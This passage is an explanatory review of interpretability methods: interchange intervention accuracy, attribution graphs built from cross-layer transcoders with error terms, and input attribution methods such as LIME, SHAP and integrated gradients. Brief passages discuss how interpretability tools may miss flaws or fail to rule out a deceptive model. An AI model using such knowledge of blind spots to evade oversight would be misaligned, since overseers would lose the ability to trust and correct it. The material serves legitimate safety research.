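Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is also an average. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an algorithm is mostly right if 70% of swaps succeed, or whether it could be completely misleading. They suggest that a network may be at different stages of a computation for different inputs. Earlier researchers had looked for the largest set of inputs on which an algorithm fits perfectly, so a single failed swap disqualified a set. Pîslar and colleagues let the required accuracy vary and allow different algorithms to explain different inputs.

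In one experiment, GPT-2 small was trained to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. Each candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which is a single number, the sum of two, or the sum of all three. The experiment used distributed alignment search to look for each variable in each of the model's 12 layers.

Up to layer 4, X, Y and Z could be located separately. By layer 11, only their total could be located. In between, every variable except the total fitted partially, and of these Z and X + Y fitted best. X + Y probably fitted better than the other pairs because the model reads from left to right and can use X, but not Z, when it processes Y.

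The total had perfect IIA in every layer, but Pîslar and colleagues call it the *trivial* algorithm because its only variable is the answer, so it doesn't show how the model computed that answer. They define an explanation's *strength* as its coverage of the inputs, meaning the share that they don't have to assign to the trivial algorithm.

A swap can tell two partial algorithms apart. For example, take (4, 2, 8) as the base and (2, 9, 7) as the source. If a block of the network stores X + Y, swapping it replaces 6 with 11, and the output should be 11 + 8 = 19. If another block stores Y + Z, its swap replaces 10 with 16, and the output should be 4 + 16 = 20.

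For each algorithm, Pîslar and colleagues try every pair of inputs in both directions and record whether both swaps, one or neither match the prediction. They then build a group of inputs for each algorithm, starting with the inputs that match the most others and adding more as long as the group's IIA stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its algorithm and repeat the procedure with the remaining inputs and algorithms. Any inputs left at the end go to the trivial algorithm.

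Suppose there are eight inputs. For X + Y, all swaps among inputs 1 to 4 match, as do swaps between input 5 and inputs 1 and 2, but no others do. For Y + Z, only swaps among inputs 5, 6 and 7 match. If we require an IIA of 1, X + Y covers four inputs (50%) and Y + Z covers three (38%). Together they cover seven (88%), and input 8 is assigned to the trivial algorithm.

If we accept an IIA of 0.8, X + Y can also cover input 5, since eight of the ten pairs among the five inputs match. This raises the coverage of X + Y alone from 50% to 63%, but some of its predictions are then wrong.

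The procedure scores swaps only within a group. Eight inputs form 28 pairs, but a group of four and a group of three contain only nine of these, so the other 19 do not affect the combined score. Splitting 1,000 inputs into two equal groups would leave out about half the pairs. More groups would leave out more, and one input per group would leave no pairs to test.

At layer 7 on the addition task, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms when the required interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was between 0.9 and 1, but not when it was 0.8.

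The other task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". There are 64 of them, since X and Y can each be true or false, the connective can be "and" or "or", and "not" can appear or be absent in three places. One set of algorithms evaluates the inside of the parentheses and then applies the outer "not". Another set moves the outer "not" inside first, which turns this example into "(not X) or Y".

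In layer 10, single algorithms covered at most 50% of the expressions with an IIA of 1. Combining an algorithm that stores X with one that stores X after its own "not", if it has one, raised this to 75%. The best combination reported in the text covered 88%, using one algorithm that stores whether X has its own "not" and another that stores X after both that "not" and the outer one. When the researchers lowered the required IIA to 0.8, every algorithm covered all the expressions, so that threshold could not distinguish between them.

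### Choosing the inputs after seeing the scores

Pîslar and colleagues use the same swaps to assign inputs to algorithms and to score the result, and they don't report a test on new inputs. They probably also trained the alignments on many of these swaps. For the logic task, they trained each alignment on 4,096 pairs, which is the number of ways to choose a base and a source from 64 expressions.

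An alignment can cover 50% of the expressions with an IIA of 1 even if it matches X to a block that has no effect on the network. In half of the 64 expressions, X makes no difference because the other side already determines the answer, as in "X and False". For these expressions, swapping X doesn't change the algorithm's output and swapping the block doesn't change the network's, so the two agree on every swap.

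Now we match X′ to another empty block. X′ is true in 16 of the remaining 32 expressions. If we assign it only those, every swap replaces true with true, so again nothing changes and IIA is 1. Two blocks that do nothing therefore cover 48 of the 64 expressions, or 75%.

Pîslar and colleagues report the same figures for X and X′. Their blocks may not be empty, since distributed alignment search looks for blocks that have the right effects, but the 75% is not evidence that these blocks have them. The 88% is better evidence, because two empty blocks that each take one group cannot cover more than 75%.

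Addition is also a better test than logic. Changing X always changes the sum, so an empty block could cover only the tenth of inputs that share the same X.

So choosing the domain afterwards can make a claim empty, but one safeguard is to count only the swaps for which the algorithm predicts a change in the answer. The example with two empty blocks has no such swaps.

Another safeguard is to replace the list of inputs with a rule. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate their method with a hypothetical network that adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is between 4 and 6, and adds all three at once if X is larger. Researchers could state a rule like this in advance and use it to predict which algorithm the network will use on any new input before running it. Their procedure instead returns a list of inputs, which gives no prediction for inputs that aren't on it.

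Researchers who don't know the rule in advance could look for one in part of the data. They might group 800 of the 1,000 sums, find a rule that predicts the groups, and use it to assign the other 200. They would also train the alignment without those 200, then measure coverage and IIA on them. The test could include swaps between groups. If the groups only reflected accidental matches, IIA should fall.

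The induction study comes closer to this. Its list of tokens depended on statistics of the text rather than on the network's behaviour, and anyone can check whether a new context ends in a listed token. The researchers also report that the hypotheses recovered less when they included all tokens, as we would expect if the list marks a real boundary. But they used the scores to revise the hypotheses, so testing the final version on fresh text would still be useful.

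### The value of an incomplete explanation

Some researchers think an explanation is worth little for AI safety unless it guarantees that nothing important is missing. They worry that developers who keep changing a model until their tools no longer find a problem may be selecting for problems the tools can't detect.

How serious this is depends on how many models have no flaw to begin with. Suppose developers have 100 candidate designs with a dangerous flaw, and their tools detect the flaw in 90 of them. If there are no other candidates, the ten designs that pass are all dangerous, so the tools don't help developers choose one. If there are also 100 safe designs, and the tools raise no false alarms, 110 designs pass and only ten of them are dangerous. In that case the check reduces the share of dangerous designs from 50% to 9%.

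A related criticism is that current explanations leave out too much to be useful. Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues debate this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), where the sceptical side argues that researchers have failed to explain much of models' performance.

A few months after Redwood published causal scrubbing, one of the researchers commented on the post that they had been wrong to think they knew what the scores meant. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but the actual scores were low enough that researchers had to decide how good a partly correct explanation is. The researcher suggested using the scores to search for explanations, then judging those explanations by whether they help with something else, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

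In a later comment, one of the researchers said the method had mainly contributed negative results, which had led the team to abandon interpretability. The researcher also doubted that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of models larger than toy models. Another researcher replied that low scores are not inevitable, because an existing explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up quite well under causal scrubbing.

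Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) also favours judging research by its results on tasks. The company's interpretability team has moved from trying to reverse engineer whole networks to working on more specific safety problems. It measures progress with *proxy tasks*, which stand in for the problems the team ultimately cares about. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, said that models are too complicated and messy for interpretability to robustly guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, though he still thinks partial understanding is useful.

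On this view, the standard account of induction could be valuable even though it recovers only 35% of the loss. It correctly leads us to expect "ley" after the second "Durs". But someone who wanted to know everything that determines where the heads attend would need the later revisions, and even those are incomplete.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the pragmatic approach, and credits simple tools with revealing behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that elaborate methods missed. But it warns that the more researchers optimize for a proxy task, the more the task is likely to drift from the goal it represents. This is similar to the worry about selecting models with incomplete tools, but here researchers are selecting their methods. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also objects that it is almost impossible to foresee how the most important breakthroughs will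 be useful. Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would change, and a requirement to show results on a task might have ruled out his work.

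## Attribution graphs: exact on one prompt through an error term

The induction hypotheses left part of the model's performance unexplained. *Attribution graphs*, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, include an error term for what they leave unexplained, so they match the network's numbers exactly on the prompt they describe.

### Features plus a remainder

Only a few of a sparse autoencoder's features are active on any input. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the full activation as

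x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε.

Here x is the activation, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, b is a constant and ε is the error term. Training pushes the error towards zero but also penalizes having many active features, so some error remains.

Suppose the activation is (3, 2, 1) and the constant is zero. The autoencoder has a feature labelled "Texas" with direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 3, and one labelled "capital city" with direction (0, 1, 0) and strength 2. Together they give (3, 2, 0). The remainder is (0, 0, 1), and adding it back gives (3, 2, 1). The directions of real features usually have many nonzero entries.

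The sum would still be exact if we relabelled the "Texas" feature as "bananas". It would also be exact if we removed the "capital city" feature, because the remainder would become (0, 2, 1). If we removed every feature, the remainder would be the whole activation. An exact sum is therefore no evidence for the labels or even for the features.

The remainder is also specific to one input. If another input gives (1, 0, 4), the features supply (1, 0, 0), leaving a remainder of (0, 0, 4). Reusing the old remainder would give a total of (1, 0, 1) instead of (1, 0, 4).

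An autoencoder rebuilds the activation it receives. A *transcoder* has the same form, but it imitates a whole MLP block by reading the block's input and predicting its output (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). The block's nonlinear step makes it hard to determine how much a feature before the block contributes to a feature after it. A transcoder replaces that step, so researchers can calculate the contribution directly.

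Transcoders may also find better features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with an autoencoder on a model whose true features are known. The transcoder had a normalized error of 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the autoencoder, and its output directions were closer to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.709 against 0.465. But a cosine of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so features can be wrong even when the error is only 1%.

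### A replacement for the MLP blocks

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Wℓ→ℓ aℓ,

where a₁ lists the strengths of the features at layer 1, and W₁→ℓ converts them into contributions at layer ℓ. The researchers trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from 2024. The largest had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku, of which an average of 88 and 235 were active per token.

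Substituting these predictions for all the MLP outputs and leaving attention as it is gives a *replacement model*. It has no error terms, so its mistakes at one layer carry over to the next. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the research model's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers restricted the test to tokens that the research model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

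Such figures depend heavily on the choice of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. That result comes from the paper's own task prompts and different transcoders, so it doesn't show that this replacement is better than Anthropic's.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model*. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the numbers it uses to rescale the residual stream, and hold these fixed. At each token and layer, they also add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. Every activation and output score then equals the original's on that prompt. They compare this to matching a curve at one point with an approximation that is exact there but drifts away elsewhere.

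### How to read and prune the graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's calculation. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. An edge from one feature to another has the value

edge = strength of the source feature × weight between the two features.

With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up, and their sum determines whether the receiving feature becomes active.

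In the example with activation (3, 2, 1), suppose a later feature, "say Austin", reads the three entries with weights 1, 1 and 4. It receives 3 from "Texas", 2 from "capital city" and 4 from the error term, for a total of 9. The error term accounts for 1/14 (about 7%) of the activation's squared length but supplies 4/9 (about 44%) of this feature's input. A small error term can have a large effect if later parts of the network are sensitive to it.

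Nothing in the graph leads into an error node, so anyone tracing an answer backwards has to stop there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, the researchers divide each edge's absolute value by the total entering the same node, which gives shares of 3/9, 2/9 and 4/9 here. To get a node's influence, they multiply the shares along each path from it to the output, then add the products. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then remove minor edges. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges. They then group features with similar roles by hand.

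Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of errors. *Completeness* is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from sources other than errors, weighted toward nodes that matter more for the output. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of starting at an error node. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because errors enter at every step. If each step gets 80% of its input from sources other than errors, a chain of two steps gets only 64%.

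Pruning lowers completeness further because the removed nodes count as errors. On one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and the default graph of 55 nodes had 0.70.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features for saying a capital. Both activated groups promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

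Šekrst and Geld point out that this graph is only a hypothesis about Haiku until someone intervenes on Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues did so after settling on their labels and groups. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the ones for saying a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made Haiku give answers that weren't capitals. The most convincing test used "California" features from a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. When the researchers activated these features in the original prompt and suppressed the "Texas" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

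Some of these checks were almost certain to pass. To suppress a feature, the researchers calculate altered MLP outputs in advance and hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that a feature's direct effects on other features up to that layer match the graph. Indirect effects at later layers and the model's answer can still differ from what the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues consider the effect on the answer the most important evidence.

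The interventions were also strong. Setting a feature to zero often wasn't enough to change the answer, so the researchers reversed its sign and sometimes increased its size. Ameisen and colleagues typically chose the layer at which the intervention had the greatest effect. Such interventions support a claim like "Texas features help produce Austin", but they don't test the precise numbers on the edges.

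Broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues then made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, and compared how the changes spread. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

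### Exact numbers, missing explanations

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The local replacement model matches Haiku's activations and outputs by construction, so it matched them on the other three-quarters too. They also say that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what Haiku does.

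In one failed analysis, a user asked Haiku for a program that searches files for passwords, disguising the request with odd spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, but almost all the graph's nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request.

Other failures come from holding attention fixed. When Haiku chose 1945 from three possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a feature marking the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified that option. The method also fails on induction, because the graph connects the earlier token to the answer without showing why the model attended to that token.

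The labels can be wrong even when the numbers are exact. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The plots showed that they had mislabelled some features when working from examples of text. They had labelled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, but it actually detected a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be less accurate for subjects such as refusals, where nobody can list every case.

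A graph for one prompt may not apply to another either. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A "say 'during'" feature found in one graph will therefore be missing from at least one of the others, even though the model gives the same answer.

### What the remainder contains

The largest cross-layer transcoders had normalized errors of 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku. Error can also vary within one model. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLP blocks in the image generator FLUX.1 schnell with transcoders. Their errors ranged from 0.1% to 1.1% for the parts that process text and from 4% to 30% for the parts that process images.

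Larger autoencoders have smaller errors, but earlier researchers found that the error seems to level off above zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the error into features that the autoencoder hasn't learned, a part that a linear function of the activation can predict, and a nonlinear part. The error therefore has some structure. Choosing the feature strengths separately for each activation explained more of the variance but reduced the nonlinear part only slightly. Using autoencoders from earlier components of the model reduced both the nonlinear part and the total error.

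Marks and colleagues measured how the error terms affect a model's answers. They studied subject-verb agreement in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". They treated each feature and error term as a node, estimated how much each node affected the choice of verb, and kept the nodes whose effect was above a threshold. To test the resulting *sparse feature circuit*, they replaced the other nodes with their average values.

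About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma's. With neurons instead of features, explaining half the performance took about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. But the node counts include error terms, each of which is a whole vector that nobody can interpret, so Marks and colleagues also ran the test without them. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted both models and limited how much performance any circuit could recover. Removing only those from the attention and MLP outputs was less disruptive.

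Disabling a few nodes in the circuit eliminated performance on the task even when all the error terms stayed in place. So the models needed both the features and the error terms to do the task properly.

An explanation with a large remainder can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On a balanced set, it predicted the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time. The researchers read the labels of the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and disabled those. Accuracy rose to 88.5% on profession and fell to 54.0% on gender, close to chance. They didn't need to know what the remainder contained, because the features they could interpret carried most of the gender information the classifier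 used.

### Right outputs from a wrong mechanism

Shrinking the remainder would not solve every problem. A transcoder could predict every MLP output perfectly and still compute it differently from the network.

Suppose a network receives two bits, a and b. Layer 1 computes p, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Layer 2 reads p and outputs q = 2p. A cross-layer transcoder can use one feature, f = max(0, a + b − 1), which contributes f at layer 1 and 2f at layer 2. This gives the right p and q for all four inputs, so every error term is zero. But the transcoder computes q directly from a and b, whereas the network computes it from p. If a and b are both 1 and we set p to 0, the network's q drops from 2 to 0, while the transcoder's q stays at 2.

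Suppressing f might not reveal the difference. If we remove its contributions from both layers of the network, q drops to 0, as the graph predicts. To find the missing step, we would have to change p alone and see whether q changes.

Training penalizes active features, and the shortcut uses only one, while copying the network's two steps would take two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the same problem in a toy model of logical operations, where the transcoder rewrites a circuit of several steps as a sum of single-step circuits. The forum post of the same title, which describes a one-week project, also reports preliminary evidence that in real language models, cross-layer transcoders and transcoders trained on one layer at a time sometimes produce sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

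Ameisen and colleagues noticed such a difference on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The graph from single-layer transcoders contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in layer 1. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it is unfaithful if the original model repeatedly reinforces "Copenhagen" from layer to layer. In the tests of how changes spread, though, the two kinds of transcoder matched the direction of the original model's responses about equally well, so single-layer transcoders aren't clearly the better choice.

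*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses another test: how closely a transcoder's response to small input changes matches that of the MLP block it imitates. In six transcoders for Gemma 3 models, the features that closely resembled single neurons accounted for essentially all of the agreement in the later layers. The other features contributed little except in the last few layers. Transcoders also scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a selection of the original neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did better than neurons on their own measures, which included how interpretable the features were and how complete the graphs were. A transcoder can evidently be easier to interpret than the neurons while responding to input changes less like the original MLP.

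Researchers are still trying to shrink the remainder. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a direct linear connection from a transcoder's input to its output, which gives a better trade-off between interpretable features and lost performance. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers. But a smaller remainder doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests on the research model, larger transcoders had smaller reconstruction errors but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the original model's response to a change, and more clearly worse at predicting the size of that response.

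## Input attributions and the neighbourhood in which they hold

An *input attribution* scores each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to the output. Unlike an attribution graph, it doesn't trace the output back through the model's internal features. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application, the scores might show that low income counted heavily against the applicant and savings slightly in their favour. People use such scores to decide what to change. But each score comes from comparing the input with certain other inputs, and it may be misleading about inputs outside that comparison.

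### A straight line near one point of a curve

Take a model with a single input that outputs f(x) = x². At x = 1, the output is 1 and the slope is 2, so the line that best matches the curve close to that point is 2x − 1. As an explanation, the line means that a small increase in x raises the output by about twice as much. Its error is

x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)².

The range of x over which the explanation holds depends on how much error we accept. If we accept errors of up to 0.01, it holds for x between 0.9 and 1.1, and raising the limit to 0.04 widens the range to between 0.8 and 1.2.

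At x = −1 the slope is −2, so raising x lowers the output. The score has changed sign, although the method works equally well at both points. Someone who concluded from the score at x = 1 that "x has a positive effect" would be wrong for half of all inputs.

### LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients

*LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates many variations of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. Variations closer to the original count for more in the fit, and the linear model's weights are the scores. LIME usually makes the variations by switching features off, for example by deleting words from a sentence, but some versions add random noise to numerical features instead.

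*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. SHAP, the best-known way of applying them to models, treats the features as players. The score of feature j is

Φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × (v(S with j) − v(S)),

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and the rest take values from a dataset. This is the same as adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the output.

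*Integrated gradients* starts from a baseline b, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line to the input x. It averages the slope for each feature along the way and multiplies by the distance that feature moved:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∇ⱼf(b + α(x − b)) dα.

For example, suppose f(x, y) = x + xy, the input is (1, 1), and missing features count as 0. The output is 2, and it would be 0 with both features missing. If we add x first, it contributes 1 and then y contributes 1. If we add y first, it contributes 0 and then x contributes 2. The Shapley values are therefore 1.5 for x and 0.5 for y, and integrated gradients gives the same scores. The scores add up to the total change of 2, but they don't predict the effect of removing one feature. Removing y alone lowers the output by 1 rather than 0.5.

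The comparison matters even with one feature. These are the scores for f(x) = x² at x = 1:

| Method | What it compares x = 1 with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Points immediately around 1 | 2 |
| LIME, with added noise | Points spread evenly on both sides of 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | The line from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | The line from 2 to 1 | −3 |
| SHAP | Data spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 0.67 |
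| SHAP | Data spread evenly from −3 to 3 | −2 |

All six scores are correct. The −3 means that the output is 3 lower at x = 1 than at x = 2. It doesn't mean that raising x lowers the output. Near x = 1, raising x raises the output.

The scores also describe the model, which may differ from the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give importance to variables that have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, another records only the noise, and the model subtracts the second reading from the first to recover the signal. The noise sensor gets a large score because the model uses it, but a doctor or engineer would be wrong to conclude from the score that the noise is related to the signal.

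### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

These methods have different origins, but Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight of them, including LIME, the kernel version of SHAP and integrated gradients, do the same kind of thing. Each one looks for the simple model g that best imitates the original model f in some neighbourhood of the input x₀:

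g* = the g that minimizes E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)].

Here ξ is a random change to the input, E is the average over such changes, and ℓ measures the disagreement between f and g. LIME and SHAP switch off random sets of features but weight the sets differently. Integrated gradients (with a baseline of zero) shrinks the whole input by a random factor and matches the slopes of f and g rather than their outputs. So when two methods give different explanations of the same prediction, both explanations may be correct, each for a different set of inputs.

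Han and colleagues then prove a *no-free-lunch theorem*. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d, where d is the smallest worst-case error that any model of the explanation's type could achieve over all inputs. For x² between −2 and 2, the best straight line is the constant 2, which is off by 2 at both ends and in the middle. So d is 2, and every line is off by at least 2 somewhere. The line 2x − 1 is off by 9 at x = −2.

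If the original model is linear, d is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere, but the methods still return different values. For f(x) = 3x at x = 2, the gradient is 3, whereas integrated gradients and the methods that switch features off return the weight times the input, which is 6. Comparing with zero can also hide an effect. If f(x) = sin(πx), the output is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so switching x off changes nothing, even though the slope at x = 1 is about −3.1.

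The choice of neighbourhood affects tests of explanations too. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from national statistics, then used several attribution methods to find the least important features for 100 inputs. If a method is right, changing those features should barely affect the prediction. When the researchers replaced the features with zero, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input did best. A benchmark for attributions therefore partly measures whether its changes resemble the ones a method was designed for, and anyone using it should first decide which changes they care about.

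### Scores that do no better than guessing

The no-free-lunch theorem is compatible with an explanation failing only far from the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that some methods can fail right beside it. Its theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function.

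Two models with one input show the problem. Model A outputs x. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls to 0.9 at x = 1.1. Both output 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires a score of 1 − 0 = 1 for each. But near x = 1, increasing x raises A's output and lowers B's, so nobody can tell from the score which way to move x to raise the output. We could also give A any score by changing its output at 0, while leaving it unchanged near x = 1.

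The theorem generalizes this to any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling. Suppose someone uses a rule to decide between them from the feature's score. Let specificity be the rule's lowest chance of being right about a rising model, and sensitivity its lowest chance of being right about a falling one. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss that ignores the model gets 0.5 for both, so the best rule can't beat it. The result requires the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood. It also requires the possible models to be flexible enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

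A Shapley value near zero doesn't imply that a feature has no effect, because the model's behaviour on the baseline can cancel out effects near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took near-zero values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival results.

The theorem is about the worst case, so one might hope that typical models are better behaved. For the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that the sign of the score at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. If a = 1, n = 2 and the baseline is −0.9 or 0.9 with equal probability, the slope is 1 but the score is −0.81. With that baseline, about 31% of models get the wrong sign. (The result seems to depend on the baseline averaging about zero, as it does here.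 With a single baseline of 0.9, only about 1% do.)

They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They moved the value of each feature they checked up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded how the network's output changed. They then tested whether the scores could predict the direction of the change, or whether the output would change much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

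The theorem doesn't rule out every attribution. All the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested describe linear models correctly, and gradients reliably detect the effects of sufficiently small changes. Nor does it prevent anyone from running the model on changed inputs and looking at the results. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in a feature, and we want to know whether it changes by at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. Running the model at n random points in that range never gives a false alarm, and detects a real effect with probability

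1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect an effect of one feature about 92% of the time. For ten features varying together, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90%, so the number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features. But the user of this approach chooses the range and the tolerance in advance, so it is clear where the answer applies.

### Explanations that come with a region

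An explanation can also come with a region in which it holds. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a person learns from an explanation beyond the prediction. They start with every function the model could be, given the prediction, and remove those that don't fit the explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if the remaining functions are less able than the full set to fit random labels (that is, if they have lower Rademacher complexity).

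By this standard, a gradient is not informative about a model that could be any differentiable function with bounded outputs. Whatever its slope at one point, such a function can bend immediately afterwards and take almost any value within its bounds. SHAP uses a larger part of the input space but is not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. A gradient is informative if we know the model's slopes are bounded and don't change too quickly.

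A developer could supply this information along with the gradient. Günther and colleagues define a *locally stable* explanation as one that includes a radius r and a number δ, such that explanations at any two points within distance r of the input differ by at most δ times the distance between them. They prove that a gradient supplied with r and δ is informative for all differentiable functions with bounded slopes, whereas the gradient alone is not.

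The slope of x² is 2x, which changes at a rate of 2, so δ is 2 here. Someone who doesn't know the formula, but knows that at x = 1 the output is 1 and the slope is 2, and that δ is 2 within a distance of 0.1, can calculate that the line 2x − 1 is off by at most (δ/2)(x − 1)². This is 0.01 at the edge of the region, which gives the same domain of validity we found from the formula. For a large network, the hard part is establishing δ, because checking sample points can't rule out a sharp bend between them. Verifiers such as those that certify small circuits would have to cover the whole region.

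*Anchors*, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced, state their own domain as a rule. If an input satisfies the rule, the model probably gives it the same label as the original input. Two numbers describe the rule:

coverage = the probability that an input satisfies the rule

precision = the probability that an input satisfying the rule gets the same label.

Suppose a model labels x "large" when x² is above 0.5, and inputs are spread evenly between −2 and 2. These are three possible anchors for x = 1:

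| Rule | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| x is at least 0.8 | 30% | 100% |
| x is at least 0.5 | 37.5% | 86% |
| x can be anything | 100% | 65% |

Coverage and precision both depend on the data. If the inputs were spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, the rule "x is at least 0.5" would cover all of them, but its precision would fall to 48%.

In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately and with less effort when they had anchors than when they had linear explanations or no explanation. However, the Alan Turing Institute notes that the method requires dividing continuous features into ranges, takes extensive sampling, and may find no rule if the required precision is too high.

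Günther and colleagues find that an anchor with 100% precision is informative even about trees of unlimited depth, because it rules out every tree that gives other labels in the region. They find that an anchor with lower precision is informative only if we know something else about the model, such as a limit on the tree's depth. At 86%, for example, a tree of unlimited depth can still give any labels to any finite set of test points in the region, by enclosing each point in a sliver too small to affect the precision. But this standard for being informative is demanding. A random input that satisfies the 86% rule still has, by definition, an 86% chance of getting the same label, and that may be all a user needs.

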